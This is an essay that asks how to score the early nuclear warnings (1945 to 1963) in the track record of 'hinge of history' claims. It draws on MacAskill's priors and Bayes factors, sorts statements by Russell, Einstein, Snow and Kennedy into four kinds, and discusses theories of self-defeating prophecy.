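# How to score a warned catastrophe that did not occur: the early nuclear alarm in the record of "decisive era" claims

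## Why the verdict on the nuclear alarm matters

The early nuclear alarm was the series of public warnings, from 1945 to about 1963, that atomic weapons would destroy civilisation unless politics changed. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (Yamaguchi, 2026) puts the deaths by the end of 1945 at 140,000 in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki. Some of those who raised the alarm had helped create the bomb. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war who oversaw its making and authorised its use, called it "a new relationship of man to the universe" (quoted in *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*). According to the History News Network, the physicist Niels Bohr had pressed a similar idea on Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, before any bomb was ready.

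No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in 1945, but the possibility still makes news. In November 2026 a television commentator claimed, without evidence, that Washington might be days from a nuclear strike on an underground site in Iran. *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026) judged any such strike very unlikely.

This history is hard to score in the track record of decisive-era claims, which are claims that the people alive at a given time have exceptional influence over humanity's whole future. Philosophers now disagree about whether such a claim is true of the present. Part of the argument rests on how often earlier claims of this kind were wrong, so it matters whether the people who sounded the alarm in 1945 were wrong.

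### The hinge of history hypothesis

The modern debate starts with the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he restated the claim as "We live during the hinge of history." What reasoning he gave was about survival. Humanity was gaining ever greater powers while it still lived on one planet. If it acted wisely for a few centuries, it could spread through the galaxy, and the most dangerous period would be over.

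In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill collected these passages and observed that Parfit never argued for the claim in print. A footnote reports that in a 2015 talk Parfit said there were many ways human history might soon end, and added that "probably nuclear war isn't one of them". Other believers in the hypothesis give nuclear weapons a much larger role. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) says they believe the arrival of these weapons began a time of unprecedented risk.

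"Most important" is vague, so MacAskill replaced it with a quantity. He defined the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it for later. Expected good is the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability. The hypothesis is then that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether impartial altruists should give now or save. Money that grows at 5% a year after inflation becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years, so saving looks attractive unless today's opportunities are exceptional.

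Under this definition, influentialness depends on what people could have done, regardless of what they did. MacAskill's example is someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will become, has the chance to talk him out of politics, and doesn't take it. That person was highly influential despite changing nothing. Similarly, a peaceful outcome can't show on its own that the people of 1945 lacked influence. But influentialness also depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer whose choice would have shaped the entire human future doesn't count as influential if they had no way of finding that out.

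Mogensen also points out that MacAskill's version of the hinge claim includes a vast future population, so it can be true only if humanity survives. Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt, which is much closer to what the nuclear warners were describing.

### Base rates, reference classes and Bayes factors

Suppose the caretaker of a block of flats logs its smoke alarms. Of the last 100, 5 were caused by fires and 95 by burnt toast. That 5% is the base rate, the share of past claims of a given kind that proved right. It serves as a starting estimate for the next claim of that kind.

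The reference class is the set of past cases that someone judges similar enough to count together. Here it is every alarm in the building, but the caretaker could have counted only the alarms that went off between midnight and dawn. If there were only four of those and two were fires, the starting estimate for an alarm at 3 a.m. might be 50%.

Now the caretaker smells burning plastic. If this smell accompanies 95% of real fires and 5% of false alarms, it is 19 times as likely when there is a fire as when there isn't. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the starting odds by it gives the new odds. A starting estimate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, which become even odds, or a 50% probability of fire. Someone who started at even odds, based on the night alarms, would end at 19 to 1, or 95%. The two results differ only because the starting estimates came from different lists of past cases.

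### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill (2019) first set out his case in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He begins with the prior, the probability one should give the hypothesis before looking at particular evidence. He reasons that nobody should start out assuming that they are special. In an example from Mogensen, each guest at a party of 20 should start by assigning a 1 in 20 chance to being the one the host admires most.

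The same reasoning applied to all of history gives very small probabilities. The post assumes a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, an early estimate of the end of time, when the last stars form naturally. That gives an expected future of at least a million centuries, and a prior of 1 in a million that the present century is the most influential. Counting only the first tenth of that span raises the prior to 1 in 100,000. In the later chapter, MacAskill counts people instead of centuries. The chance of being among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion if a trillion trillion people are to come, and 1 in 100 million if a hundred trillion are.

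He calls this a base-rates argument, but the number comes from counting the centuries or people still to come, not from checking how earlier decisive-era claims turned out. The verdict on the nuclear alarm therefore can't change it. The alarm becomes relevant in the next steps, which concern the evidence.

Evidence can overcome a low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people who see the cards laid out rightly believe that the order occurred. MacAskill replies that the hinge hypothesis is also "fishy", like a pack that comes out in perfect order, two to ace in each suit. The sensible conclusion about such a pack is that nobody shuffled it, because that explanation isn't wildly improbable and would make the order likely. When someone seems to be living at the hinge of history, the rival explanation is that the person has reasoned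 badly.

MacAskill's 2019 post cites some familiar biases as reasons to expect bad reasoning. Present events are more vivid than future ones, and people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to believe that the risk is high. He also appeals to the record, writing that people have been poor judges of the importance of historical developments and often regard new technologies as more dangerous than they are. His examples are nuclear power, manure from horse-drawn carts, genetically modified organisms, the bicycle, the train and many modern drugs.

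The list does not include nuclear weapons, and the items on it are not obviously decisive-era claims, since few people who feared the bicycle can have thought that humanity's whole future depended on it. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that the examples are "just anecdotes" and says he would love to see a thorough investigation of how often people overreact and underreact to technological developments. The chapter keeps the remark about a poor track record but drops the examples.

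MacAskill also estimates the probability of misleading evidence. He assumes that people at the true hinge would certainly have evidence that seemed to show it, and suggests a probability of about 0.01 that people at some other time would have such evidence too. That estimate would be reasonable if just one century in the past 10,000 years had given its inhabitants strong-seeming grounds for believing they lived at the hinge. The Bayes factor is then 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

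He thinks that 0.01 is conservative, so the factor is at most 100. More centuries with false signs would make it smaller. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take a factor of about 10,000, whereas a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a factor of around 3. Harris calculates in *Summary*, a short account of the chapter, that starting from the chapter's prior of 1 in 100 million would require about 3 million times the evidence of such a trial. In 2019 MacAskill's own final estimate, after allowing for ways in which the present really is unusual, was between 0.1% and 1%, which he said felt "very made-up".

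### How much depends on the record

The conclusion depends mostly on the prior, which critics challenged at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher and a colleague of MacAskill's in the effective altruism movement, replied under the 2019 post that a prior over an open-ended future should decline with time, because an early catastrophe or an early permanent settlement of values rules out later ones. He used Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not happened in n periods has a probability of 1 in n + 2 of happening in the next. Homo sapiens has existed for some 2,000 centuries, which gives a probability of about 1 in 2,000 for this century. Ord preferred to measure history in lives, and since about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, his prior was about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule.

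MacAskill answered that the rule gives wrong answers for similar superlatives. Under it, the first human would assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions more would follow. Ord conceded a different weakness, which is that his prior, in its cleanest form, makes it very surprising that the decisive event hasn't already happened.

Mogensen objects that the 2019 post set the prior at 1 divided by the average N, where N is the number of centuries in the future. If N is uncertain, the prior should instead be the average of 1/N over its possible values. Suppose humanity is equally likely to last one more century or a million more. The average future is about 500,000 centuries, which suggests a prior of 1 in 500,000. But there is a 50% chance that this century is the only one left, and therefore the most influential one left, so the correct prior is about one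 half. MacAskill amended the post in March 2020 to say that he meant the prior to be 1/N on the assumption that civilisation lasts N centuries, and that the claim under test included an enormous future. This fixes the arithmetic but sets aside the short futures that the nuclear warners feared.

The prior determines how much the track record matters. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, a Bayes factor of 100 gives a posterior of 1 in 1,000 and a factor of 10 gives 1 in 10,000, and few people would act differently on the two. With Ord's prior of 5%, the same factors give 84% and about 34%. For someone who starts with Ord's prior, the conclusion depends almost entirely on how frequent false alarms have been in history.

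The historical record is also hard to score. MacAskill lists times that might have looked like the hinge to those living through them, including the colonial period and the two world wars. Later in the same post, he lists candidates for times that really were unusually influential, including the colonial period, the Second World War, and the Cold War for its contest between liberalism and communism. The two lists don't strictly contradict each other. Only one time can be the most influential ever, so nearly every claim to that title must be false, and a long list of false claims is little evidence about anyone's judgement. The looser decisive-era claim, that an age has exceptional influence, can be true of more than one age.

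The chapter also gives an older example. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin state in ancient China, who urged his ruler to annex the rival lords because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill presents this as a case of someone overrating the importance of the present. But Qin did conquer its rivals and found the first Chinese empire, so it isn't clear that Li Si's claim should count as a miss.

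People also disagree about the middle of the twentieth century. Carl Shulman, a researcher MacAskill credits as an influence, commented on the post that 1960 was quite plausibly a much better time than the present for one additional altruist to work on reducing long-run risks, partly because so few others were doing it. If he is right, a decisive-era claim made in 1960 was correct even though no war followed. MacAskill's chapter gives a reason to doubt this, which is that people knew less then. The idea of nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, dates only from the 1980s.

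MacAskill has since changed his view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that he now takes seriously the prospect of human-level artificial intelligence within a few years, and that the coming decade really may be special. One of his reasons was again a track record. He thought that people who reasoned from the mechanics of a particular case had done better than people who expected broad trends to continue, and he cited the early spread of the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI. He had kept this tally informally and wished he had kept it more formally. The systematic study he asked for in 2019 would have helped him form both his earlier view and his current one.

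### Three verdicts

Whoever undertakes that study will have to enter the early nuclear alarm somehow, and there are three candidates.

- **Failed prophecy:** the warners foretold a catastrophe, it did not come, and their alarm belongs with the false ones.
- **Correct warning that prompted prevention:** the danger was real, people acted because they had heard about it, and the catastrophe stayed away for that reason.
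- **Unresolved risk:** the danger was real and still is, and 81 years without a nuclear war are too few to settle the matter.

The caretaker's log has the same problem on a small scale. An alarm sounds, a neighbour takes a smoking pan off the stove, and there is no fire. The log has columns only for fires and false alarms, and this event fits neither.

Traces of all these verdicts appear in public argument. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has published on the history of such fears as "nuclear alarmism", a term that suggests the first verdict. The Norwegian Nobel Committee came close to the second when it gave the 2024 Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo, a movement of atomic bomb survivors. In a statement included in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Hibakusha group receives Nobel Peace Prize* (2024), the committee credited the survivors with contributing greatly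 to the taboo against using nuclear weapons. SpaceWar reported that at the award ceremony that December, the committee's chairman warned that a nuclear war "could destroy our civilisation", which is close to the third verdict. The committee evidently saw no conflict between the second and third verdicts, and there need not be one, because a warning can have helped for 81 years while the danger remains.

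## What the nuclear warners said, and which statements failed

Whether the early nuclear warnings count as failed prophecies depends on the warners' exact words. Some warners predicted a nuclear war. Others wrote that one would come unless governments changed course, that one might come, or that only a particular reform could stop it. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war can disprove some of these statements but not others.

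### Four kinds of statement

A statement can be scored only if we know what event it predicted, by when, with what probability and under what condition.

"This building will burn down before spring" is an unconditional prediction with an event, a deadline and a probability close to 1. If the building is still standing in spring, the prediction was false, no matter why the building survived.

Suppose a caretaker warns that a building will burn down before spring unless somebody fixes the wiring. The high probability of fire applies only if nobody acts, so the warning can be properly tested only if everyone ignores it. If an electrician fixes the wiring in January, nobody will find out whether the caretaker was right.

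"There is a one in five chance of a fire before spring" is a statement of risk. One winter without a fire can't refute it, because that was the more likely outcome.

An only-remedy claim is a claim that only a given policy can prevent a disaster, such as "Only tearing out every wire can save this building". It is logically similar to the warning, because it amounts to "unless we tear out every wire, the building will burn", but its condition is narrower. "Something about the wiring" could be a new fuse box or a switch turned off at night. The only-remedy claim is false if any of these less drastic measures works.

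A warning also turns into a prediction if the speaker doubts that anyone will listen. The chance of a fire is at least the chance of a fire if nobody makes repairs, multiplied by the chance that nobody does. A caretaker who puts both at 90% has in effect predicted a fire with a probability of at least 81%, even though the warning contains the word "unless".

### The first ten years

Some predictions of doom were unconditional, and *Atomic Obsession*, by the political scientist John Mueller (2010), collects several. The novelist H. G. Wells, ill and embittered, wrote in his last works that the end of everything people call life was "close at hand and cannot be evaded". Joseph Grew, an American ambassador, concluded in 1945 that a future war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". Wells gave a loose deadline, and Grew gave none.

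The philosopher Bertrand Russell was more typical. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) interrupted an account of atomic theory to note that he had just learned of the bombing of Nagasaki. "Either war or civilization must end," he wrote, and he argued that ending war required giving an international authority the sole power to make the new bombs. He called this Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would agree to pool its arms. The only alternative he saw was for the United States to force everyone else to disarm while it alone had the bomb, and he didn't expect it to try. His warning was therefore close to a prediction, and he went on to discuss what might follow "the next world war" as though he expected one.

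Some of what he foresaw in that article came true. He assumed that Russia and Britain would soon start work on their own bombs, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 and Britain in October 1952. He also correctly predicted that neither superpower would pool its weapons, but he was wrong that nations would probably fight over uranium as they had over oil. His description of a war in which both sides used atomic bombs, with every large city gone and the survivors living in small farming communities, is untested because no such war has happened.

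Scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the sites of the wartime bomb project, were firmer about the remedy. According to Inkstick, an online magazine on security policy, four of them wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics asking for advice on establishing a world government. They held that no confederation could bring lasting peace, and that the world government had to come "soon if another war is to be averted". They were therefore claiming that world government was the only remedy, with "soon" as a loose deadline.

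Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, made a similar claim in a memorandum to his cabinet on 28 August 1945. The National Archives' *Only a bold course can save civilisation* takes its title from his words. Roughly, he wanted the great powers to give up war and territorial ambition. They didn't, and in January 1947 Attlee and his cabinet secretly authorised a British bomb. But he had set no date by which civilisation would be lost, though he did tell his colleagues that time was short, and a critic could reasonably treat that as a deadline.

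Attlee also wrote that Britain and the United States were "responsible as never before for the future of the human race". This is a very clear decisive-era claim, and the peace that followed does not by itself refute it.

Einstein's best-known lines are harder to score. In 1946 he wrote that the atom had changed everything except "our modes of thinking", and that people were therefore drifting "toward unparalleled catastrophe", but he gave no date. Mueller also quotes him as saying that war is inevitable "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power". If any war counts, the Korean War confirmed this within a few years. If he meant a war between the great powers, which seems much more likely, the claim cannot be shown false while such nations exist.

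Russell's most quoted forecast comes from the essay *The Future of Mankind*, which UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950 and the Cato Institute to 1951. He wrote that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century. Human life would end, a catastrophic fall in population would return the survivors to barbarism, or a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons would unite the world.

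In July 1955 Russell, Einstein and several colleagues issued a joint manifesto. By then, hydrogen bombs could be a thousand or more times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In the passages reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, the signatories argue that the world might recover within a few centuries if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died. They worried more that the new bombs could gradually spread destruction over a far wider area. They said experts thought a war with hydrogen bombs might quite possibly end the human race, though none would call the worst results certain. They warned of "the risk of universal death" if people could not forget their quarrels.

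That is a statement of risk. Stimson had made one before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, when he told a meeting on 31 May 1945 that the project might mean the doom of civilisation or its perfection. The warners did not grow more cautious over time. In 1957, two years after the manifesto, Russell called nuclear war a statistical near-certainty.

### Snow, Kahn and the missing conditions

The most notorious claim of certainty came from C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist. In 1960 he gave a speech, "The moral un-neutrality of science", to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which appears in full at the end of his *The Physicists* (1980). The Cato Institute says Snow proclaimed it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Mueller says the same in his preface, where he calls Snow "a distinguished pundit".

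In the body of the book, however, Mueller reports the claim as a conditional one, that a bomb was certain to go off within ten years if the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union continued and accelerated. Critics who leave out this condition misrepresent a conditional warning as an unconditional prediction.

Snow's warning can be defended only if its condition, that the arms race continue and accelerate, was not met. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the two governments signed some arms control agreements, but as Mueller points out, these did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity at all. The Soviet Union began an expensive build-up, and by the early 1970s each side had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The race therefore seems to have continued and accelerated, yet no bomb went off by 1970 except in tests. Snow's condition, as Mueller reports it, was about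 the race itself, so on that wording the warning failed. A defender could still argue that the agreements, starting with the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, were a real change of course.

Mueller's preface also omits a condition from John McCone's prediction, as it does from Snow's. Mueller writes there that McCone, the director of the CIA, prophesied that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China had the bomb. In a later chapter, Mueller reports McCone's claim as being that war was almost inevitable unless a much stronger Western alliance met the Chinese threat.

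Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, hedged more than either of them. He thought it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades, which left some chance that it could. The world did live with an arms race for decades, but whether it was uncontrolled is debatable, since even weak agreements are a form of control.

Kahn also said he firmly believed that without "more serious and sober thought" about strategy, the world would not reach 2000 without a cataclysm, and might not even reach 1965. This claim seems impossible to check, because strategists produced an enormous literature in the years that followed and nobody can say whether it contained enough sober thought to meet his condition.

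### How many countries would have the bomb

Forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons usually included numbers and dates, which makes them easier to score. In 1958 the National Planning Association, an American research group, predicted a rapid rise in the number of atomic powers by the mid-1960s. The same year, US intelligence agencies thought 16 states might well have nuclear weapons by 1968. John F. Kennedy said during his 1960 presidential campaign that "ten, fifteen, twenty" countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964.

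By the end of 1964, five countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had tested its first bomb that October. Kennedy had said only that there "might be" more, but people will take a date and three numbers as a forecast. His lowest number was ten, twice the actual count. Snow said in his 1960 speech that China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, but he was right only about China.

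In 1963 Kennedy received a Defense Department list of 20 potential nuclear countries and pushed the feared date back by a few years. He said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, "unless we are successful". Mueller found that only three countries on the list, China, Israel and India, had built the bomb. But this time Kennedy's warning was conditional, and his government and its successors did work to stop the spread, so we can't tell from the count alone what would have happened if they hadn't.

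He had no such excuse for thinking that China would dominate South East Asia as soon as it had the bomb. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, correctly argued in internal reports at the time that China would avoid rash military action and nuclear blackmail, and that its bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia.

These errors came from more than fear. According to The National Archives, a meeting of Britain's military chiefs reported in December 1945 that 17 nations had the potential to develop atomic weapons. The chiefs also thought Britain and Canada together could be making 60 bombs a year by 1950, but Britain didn't test its first until 1952. They overestimated their own side too, which suggests that people in general underestimated how hard these weapons were to make.

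A forecast of how many countries will have the bomb is also a poor substitute for a decisive-era claim. Kennedy regarded the spread of the weapons as "the greatest possible danger", but the war that the warners feared could have happened with only two hostile nuclear states.

### The statements marked

The table sorts the main statements into the four kinds. "Untested" means the condition was not met, and "open" means nothing so far could have settled the matter.

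| Statement | Kind | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wells, last writings: the end of life is close and unavoidable | Unconditional prediction | False |
| Russell, 1945: the Soviet Union and Britain will soon work on their own bombs | Unconditional prediction | True |
| Russell, 1945: if both sides use atomic bombs, all large cities will be destroyed | Warning | Untested |
| Oak Ridge scientists, 1945: world government soon, or another war | Only-remedy claim | False |
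| Attlee, 1945: only a bold course can save civilisation | Only-remedy claim | Open, or false if "time is short" sets a deadline |
| Attlee, 1945: Britain and the US are responsible as never before for humanity's future | Decisive-era claim | Open |
| Einstein: war is inevitable while powerful sovereign nations exist | Only-remedy claim | Open, with no deadline |
| Einstein, 1946: a drift toward catastrophe | Statement of risk | Open |
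| Russell, 1950 or 1951: one of three outcomes by 2000 | Prediction with an escape clause | False on any reading that gives it content |
| Russell, Einstein and others, 1955: the risk of universal death | Statement of risk | Open |
| Snow, 1960: bombs will go off within ten years if the arms race continues and accelerates | Warning | False, unless the agreements from 1963 count as a change of course |
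| Kahn: the world is most unlikely to survive decades of an uncontrolled arms race | Warning | Untested, if weak agreements count as control |
| Kennedy, 1960: perhaps ten to twenty nuclear countries by 1964 | Statement of risk, usually read as a forecast | False as a forecast |
| Kennedy, 1963: perhaps fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless prevention succeeds | Warning | Untested |

### The case for failed prophecy

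The failed predictions follow a pattern that helps the critics. When a warner gave a date by which a catastrophe would occur or many new countries would have nuclear weapons, the date passed without it happening. Nearly all the errors were also overestimates. Mueller writes that even the supposedly optimistic forecasts of the weapons' spread proved too pessimistic. If these had been honest guesses with ordinary errors, some should have been too low.

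The conditions attached to the warnings excuse the warners less than they seem to. A warning is untested when people heed it, but nations did not make the central change that Russell, Einstein and the Oak Ridge scientists said was necessary, which was to give up sovereign control of the weapons. The superpowers then built arsenals far larger than those that had frightened people in the 1940s. If the warners had understood the situation, disaster should have followed, but no nuclear war occurred.

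The claims that world government was the only remedy do the most damage to the alarm's reputation. When the Oak Ridge scientists wrote that world government had to come soon, they ruled out any arrangement in which rival armed states kept avoiding war with each other. The world has lived under such an arrangement for 81 years. Einstein set no deadline, so his claim has not failed, but it deserves no credit for that because it could not have failed by now.

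The warners could have known better, since some of their contemporaries did. Johnson judged China correctly from inside the State Department. Churchill suggested in 1955 that safety might be "the sturdy child of terror", which allowed for the outcome that occurred, whether or not terror caused it. Mueller complains, with some support from the Oak Ridge letters, that the atomic scientists wrote about politics with an "evangelical certainty" they would never have used about the physical world.

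The sample is a problem, though, because a search for predicted disasters that never happened will find only failures and can't show how often predictions fail. Russell made his correct forecast about Soviet and British bombs in the same article as his demand for an international authority, and a fair count has to include both. It also has to restore the conditions that critics leave out, even when doing so doesn't change the score, as with Snow.

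### What a false certainty discredits

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war between 1960 and 1970 was one in three. The decade would then probably have passed without one, as it did. Snow would still have been wrong to be certain, but his audience would have been right to be frightened. The failure of the stronger claim therefore doesn't show that the weaker one was wrong.

It does matter why someone believed the weaker claim. A listener who thought the danger serious because Snow, an eminent man with scientific training, was sure of it has lost a good part of that reason. Snow was sure of something false, so his judgement on related questions should now count for less. His error doesn't affect the reasoning of a listener who thought the danger serious because two hostile governments had hydrogen bombs.

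Einstein inferred the danger from a general rule that powerful sovereign nations must sooner or later fight. Eight decades without a war between the nuclear superpowers count against that rule, at least in the form that would make war likely within a lifetime, so any risk estimate based on it should also fall. The warning in the 1955 manifesto rested instead on what hydrogen bombs do and on the existence of a quarrel that might lead to their use, and neither premise has turned out false.

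Critics can argue, as Mueller does, that the danger was always small, but they need evidence about what governments intended. That conclusion doesn't follow from Snow's overconfidence.

### Russell's escape clause

None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by the end of 2000. Either he was wrong, then, or something quite unforeseeable had occurred.

A writer in UnHerd offered ten candidates for the unforeseeable thing, some of them jokes. The serious ones include mutual deterrence, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the trouble of building a whole nuclear arsenal, and people's habit of muddling through. The most disturbing is luck. In 1983 a Soviet warning system showed an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, realised it was a false alarm.

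Few of these were entirely unforeseeable in 1950. The National Archives finds traces of the idea of mutual deterrence in British papers from just after the war, and Churchill was describing its possible benefits by 1955. People who had never thought about the matter would have expected the world to muddle through. Anyone could have foreseen that a warning system would sometimes give a false alarm and that a sensible officer might doubt it, as Petrov did. His doubt explains how the world got through one night in 1983, but not the rest of the half-century. The Soviet collapse is the best candidate for an unforeseeable development, but it came only at the end of 1991, after four decades in which none of the three outcomes had occurred.

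Russell's defenders could read the clause more generously, so that it covers anything he failed to list. His forecast would then be that one of three things will happen unless something else does. No event could refute that forecast, but it would also be uninformative.

The clause is best read as a rough statement of probability. Russell thought one of his three outcomes would almost certainly occur, but he allowed a small chance of something else. If he would have put that chance at 5%, he was giving odds of 19 to 1 against what happened. Unlikely things do happen, so this doesn't strictly refute him, but it is a bad miss for such a confident forecast.

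One of the three outcomes on Russell's list was a united world at peace, though critics quote the list as a prophecy of doom. Like the Oak Ridge scientists in 1945, Russell wrongly ruled out the possibility that rival states could keep their weapons without a catastrophe, in his case until 2000. Someone can reject his list for that reason and still believe that the first two outcomes had a considerable chance of happening.

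## Predictions that defeat themselves

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that becomes false, or less probable, because people heard it and acted. Snow's defenders could say that his certainty about a nuclear explosion by 1970 frightened somebody into preventing one, and that marking him wrong punishes him for being useful. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have tried to define the idea exactly since the 1940s, mostly using examples about banks, wheat and elections, but each of their definitions is hard to apply to the nuclear alarm.

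### From Merton to Kopec

The sociologist Robert Merton was mainly interested in predictions that make themselves come true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he described a sound bank that collapses because depositors hear that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote, he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it "fails to be borne out".

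Another of his examples shows how a frightening forecast can make people less safe. Two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's moves by building up arms, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Grew's 1945 remark that war with the Soviet Union was certain could have had this effect if enough officials had believed it.

Merton's footnote covers only prophecies that failed. It might fit Snow, but it can't fit the 1955 manifesto, which spoke only of a risk.

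The philosopher Roger Buck tried to be more exact in 1963. In his wheat example, quoted by Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, an economist foresees a glut and a sharp fall in the price. Growers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise. Buck called a prediction "reflexive" if it met four conditions:

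1. It would have changed from true to false, or the reverse, if its publication had been different.
2. Publication was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that moved them.
3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected by the predictor, by whoever calls the prediction reflexive, or by the people being told that it is.

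The first condition requires a comparison with a world in which the nuclear warners kept quiet, which nobody can observe. The second is doubtful because the people who controlled the weapons had little need of newspaper warnings to make them afraid. Stimson talked about the doom of civilisation in a meeting before any bomb had gone off. Governments certainly didn't act on the warnings in the way Russell asked, though the same fear may have led them to do other things. The condition about surprise is the oddest, because a warner who hopes to be heeded isn't surprised when it happens. Whether the warning counts may therefore depend on whether some bystander is surprised.

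In 1973 George Romanos replaced the four conditions with one: the way someone words and spreads a prediction must help cause it to come true or false. In 1976 Mary Vetterling dropped the wording and kept the spreading. This definition is simpler, but too broad. Harel imagines a scholar who predicts how many papers certain journals will publish, and whose own paper brings the total up to the predicted number, although nobody has reacted to the prediction. By the same definition, a leaflet predicting war would fulfil itself if the aircraft dropping it set off an air defence alert and a war, even if nobody had read a copy.

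Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, also found the definition too narrow, because Romanos required publication to be enough to bring the event about. Kopec imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones needs all ten coins, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who hadn't planned to vote turn out for him, so Smith now needs all ten coins. The broadcast has made Jones's win almost certain but hasn't guaranteed it, so by Romanos's test the prediction didn't fulfil itself.

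Kopec calls a prediction strongly reflexive if publishing it is enough to change whether it comes true, and weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event. The weak version fits the nuclear alarm better. Russell's articles may have made war somewhat less likely, but nobody thinks they made it impossible.

We cannot tell from a single outcome whether a warning changed the probability of war. If the warnings cut the chance of war from 60% to 30%, peace became the more likely outcome, but it already had a 40% chance without them. Almost any widely read statement about war must also shift the probability of war slightly, up or down. Calling a warning weakly reflexive is therefore very little reason to credit the warner until someone estimates the size and direction of the shift.

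### What the outcome can still prove

Kopec also worked out that if publishing a warning was certain to prevent a war, peace had a probability of 1 whether the reasoning behind the warning was sound or foolish. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the peace is no evidence either way. Someone who believes the nuclear warnings were certain to prevent war can't use the peace to show that the danger was real or that it was imaginary.

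Almost anything can happen with weakly reflexive predictions. In Kopec's example, three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst theorises that A will vote for X and predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X favours the theory by a factor of 3.

Now the analyst announces the prediction over a loudspeaker. If the only effect is that B votes for X, the factor drops to 2. A might instead toss first and tell the others, who both vote for X if A is voting for Y. Then X is certain to win if the theory is false, and the factor is 3/4, which makes the predicted result evidence against the theory. If the others follow A only when A votes for X, the factor rises to 4.

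The same arithmetic applies to the peace after 1945. As an invented example, suppose the risk of war without warnings was 0.6 on a grave view of the danger and 0.05 on a mild view. Peace then had a probability of 0.4 on the grave view and 0.95 on the mild one, so it favours the mild view by about 2.4 to 1. If warnings halved the grave risk and left the mild one unchanged, the probability of peace on the grave view rises to 0.7 and the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1. In this example, a heeded warning makes the peace weaker evidence against the people who gave it, but does not make it evidence that they were right.

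### A before and an after

Harel objects to definitions that depend on what would have happened if a forecaster had kept quiet, because scientists can't measure that. His own definition compares two periods and applies to the theory behind the predictions. A theory defeats itself when its predictions of some quantity were true in an earlier period but false in a later one. People in the later period must also have believed the prediction, and that belief must explain a reaction that was enough to make the prediction false.

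The wheat economist can use this test if he first checks privately that his theory predicts prices correctly, then publishes it and sees it fail as the growers cut back. Had the theory failed before anyone knew of it, he would have less reason to blame the growers. Harel also applies the definition to the snow leopard. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the species to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and by 2017 it was no longer officially endangered.

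Nuclear war offers no such "before". There were no rival nuclear states before the warnings began, so no theory of war between them could have built up a record of success. A broader theory could have, such as Einstein's rule that powerful sovereign nations must eventually fight. Two world wars had supported it by 1945, and the superpowers never fought each other directly afterwards. With a deadline added, the rule might pass for a true prediction followed by a false one. But the bomb and the warnings about it arrived at almost the same time, and fear of the weapon may have kept the peace even without the warnings.

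Harel's definition also depends partly on a counterfactual, because deciding whether people's reaction was enough to prevent a war means asking whether the war would have come without it. The Cold War is a single case, so it can't help answer that kind of question the way a long series of wheat harvests can.

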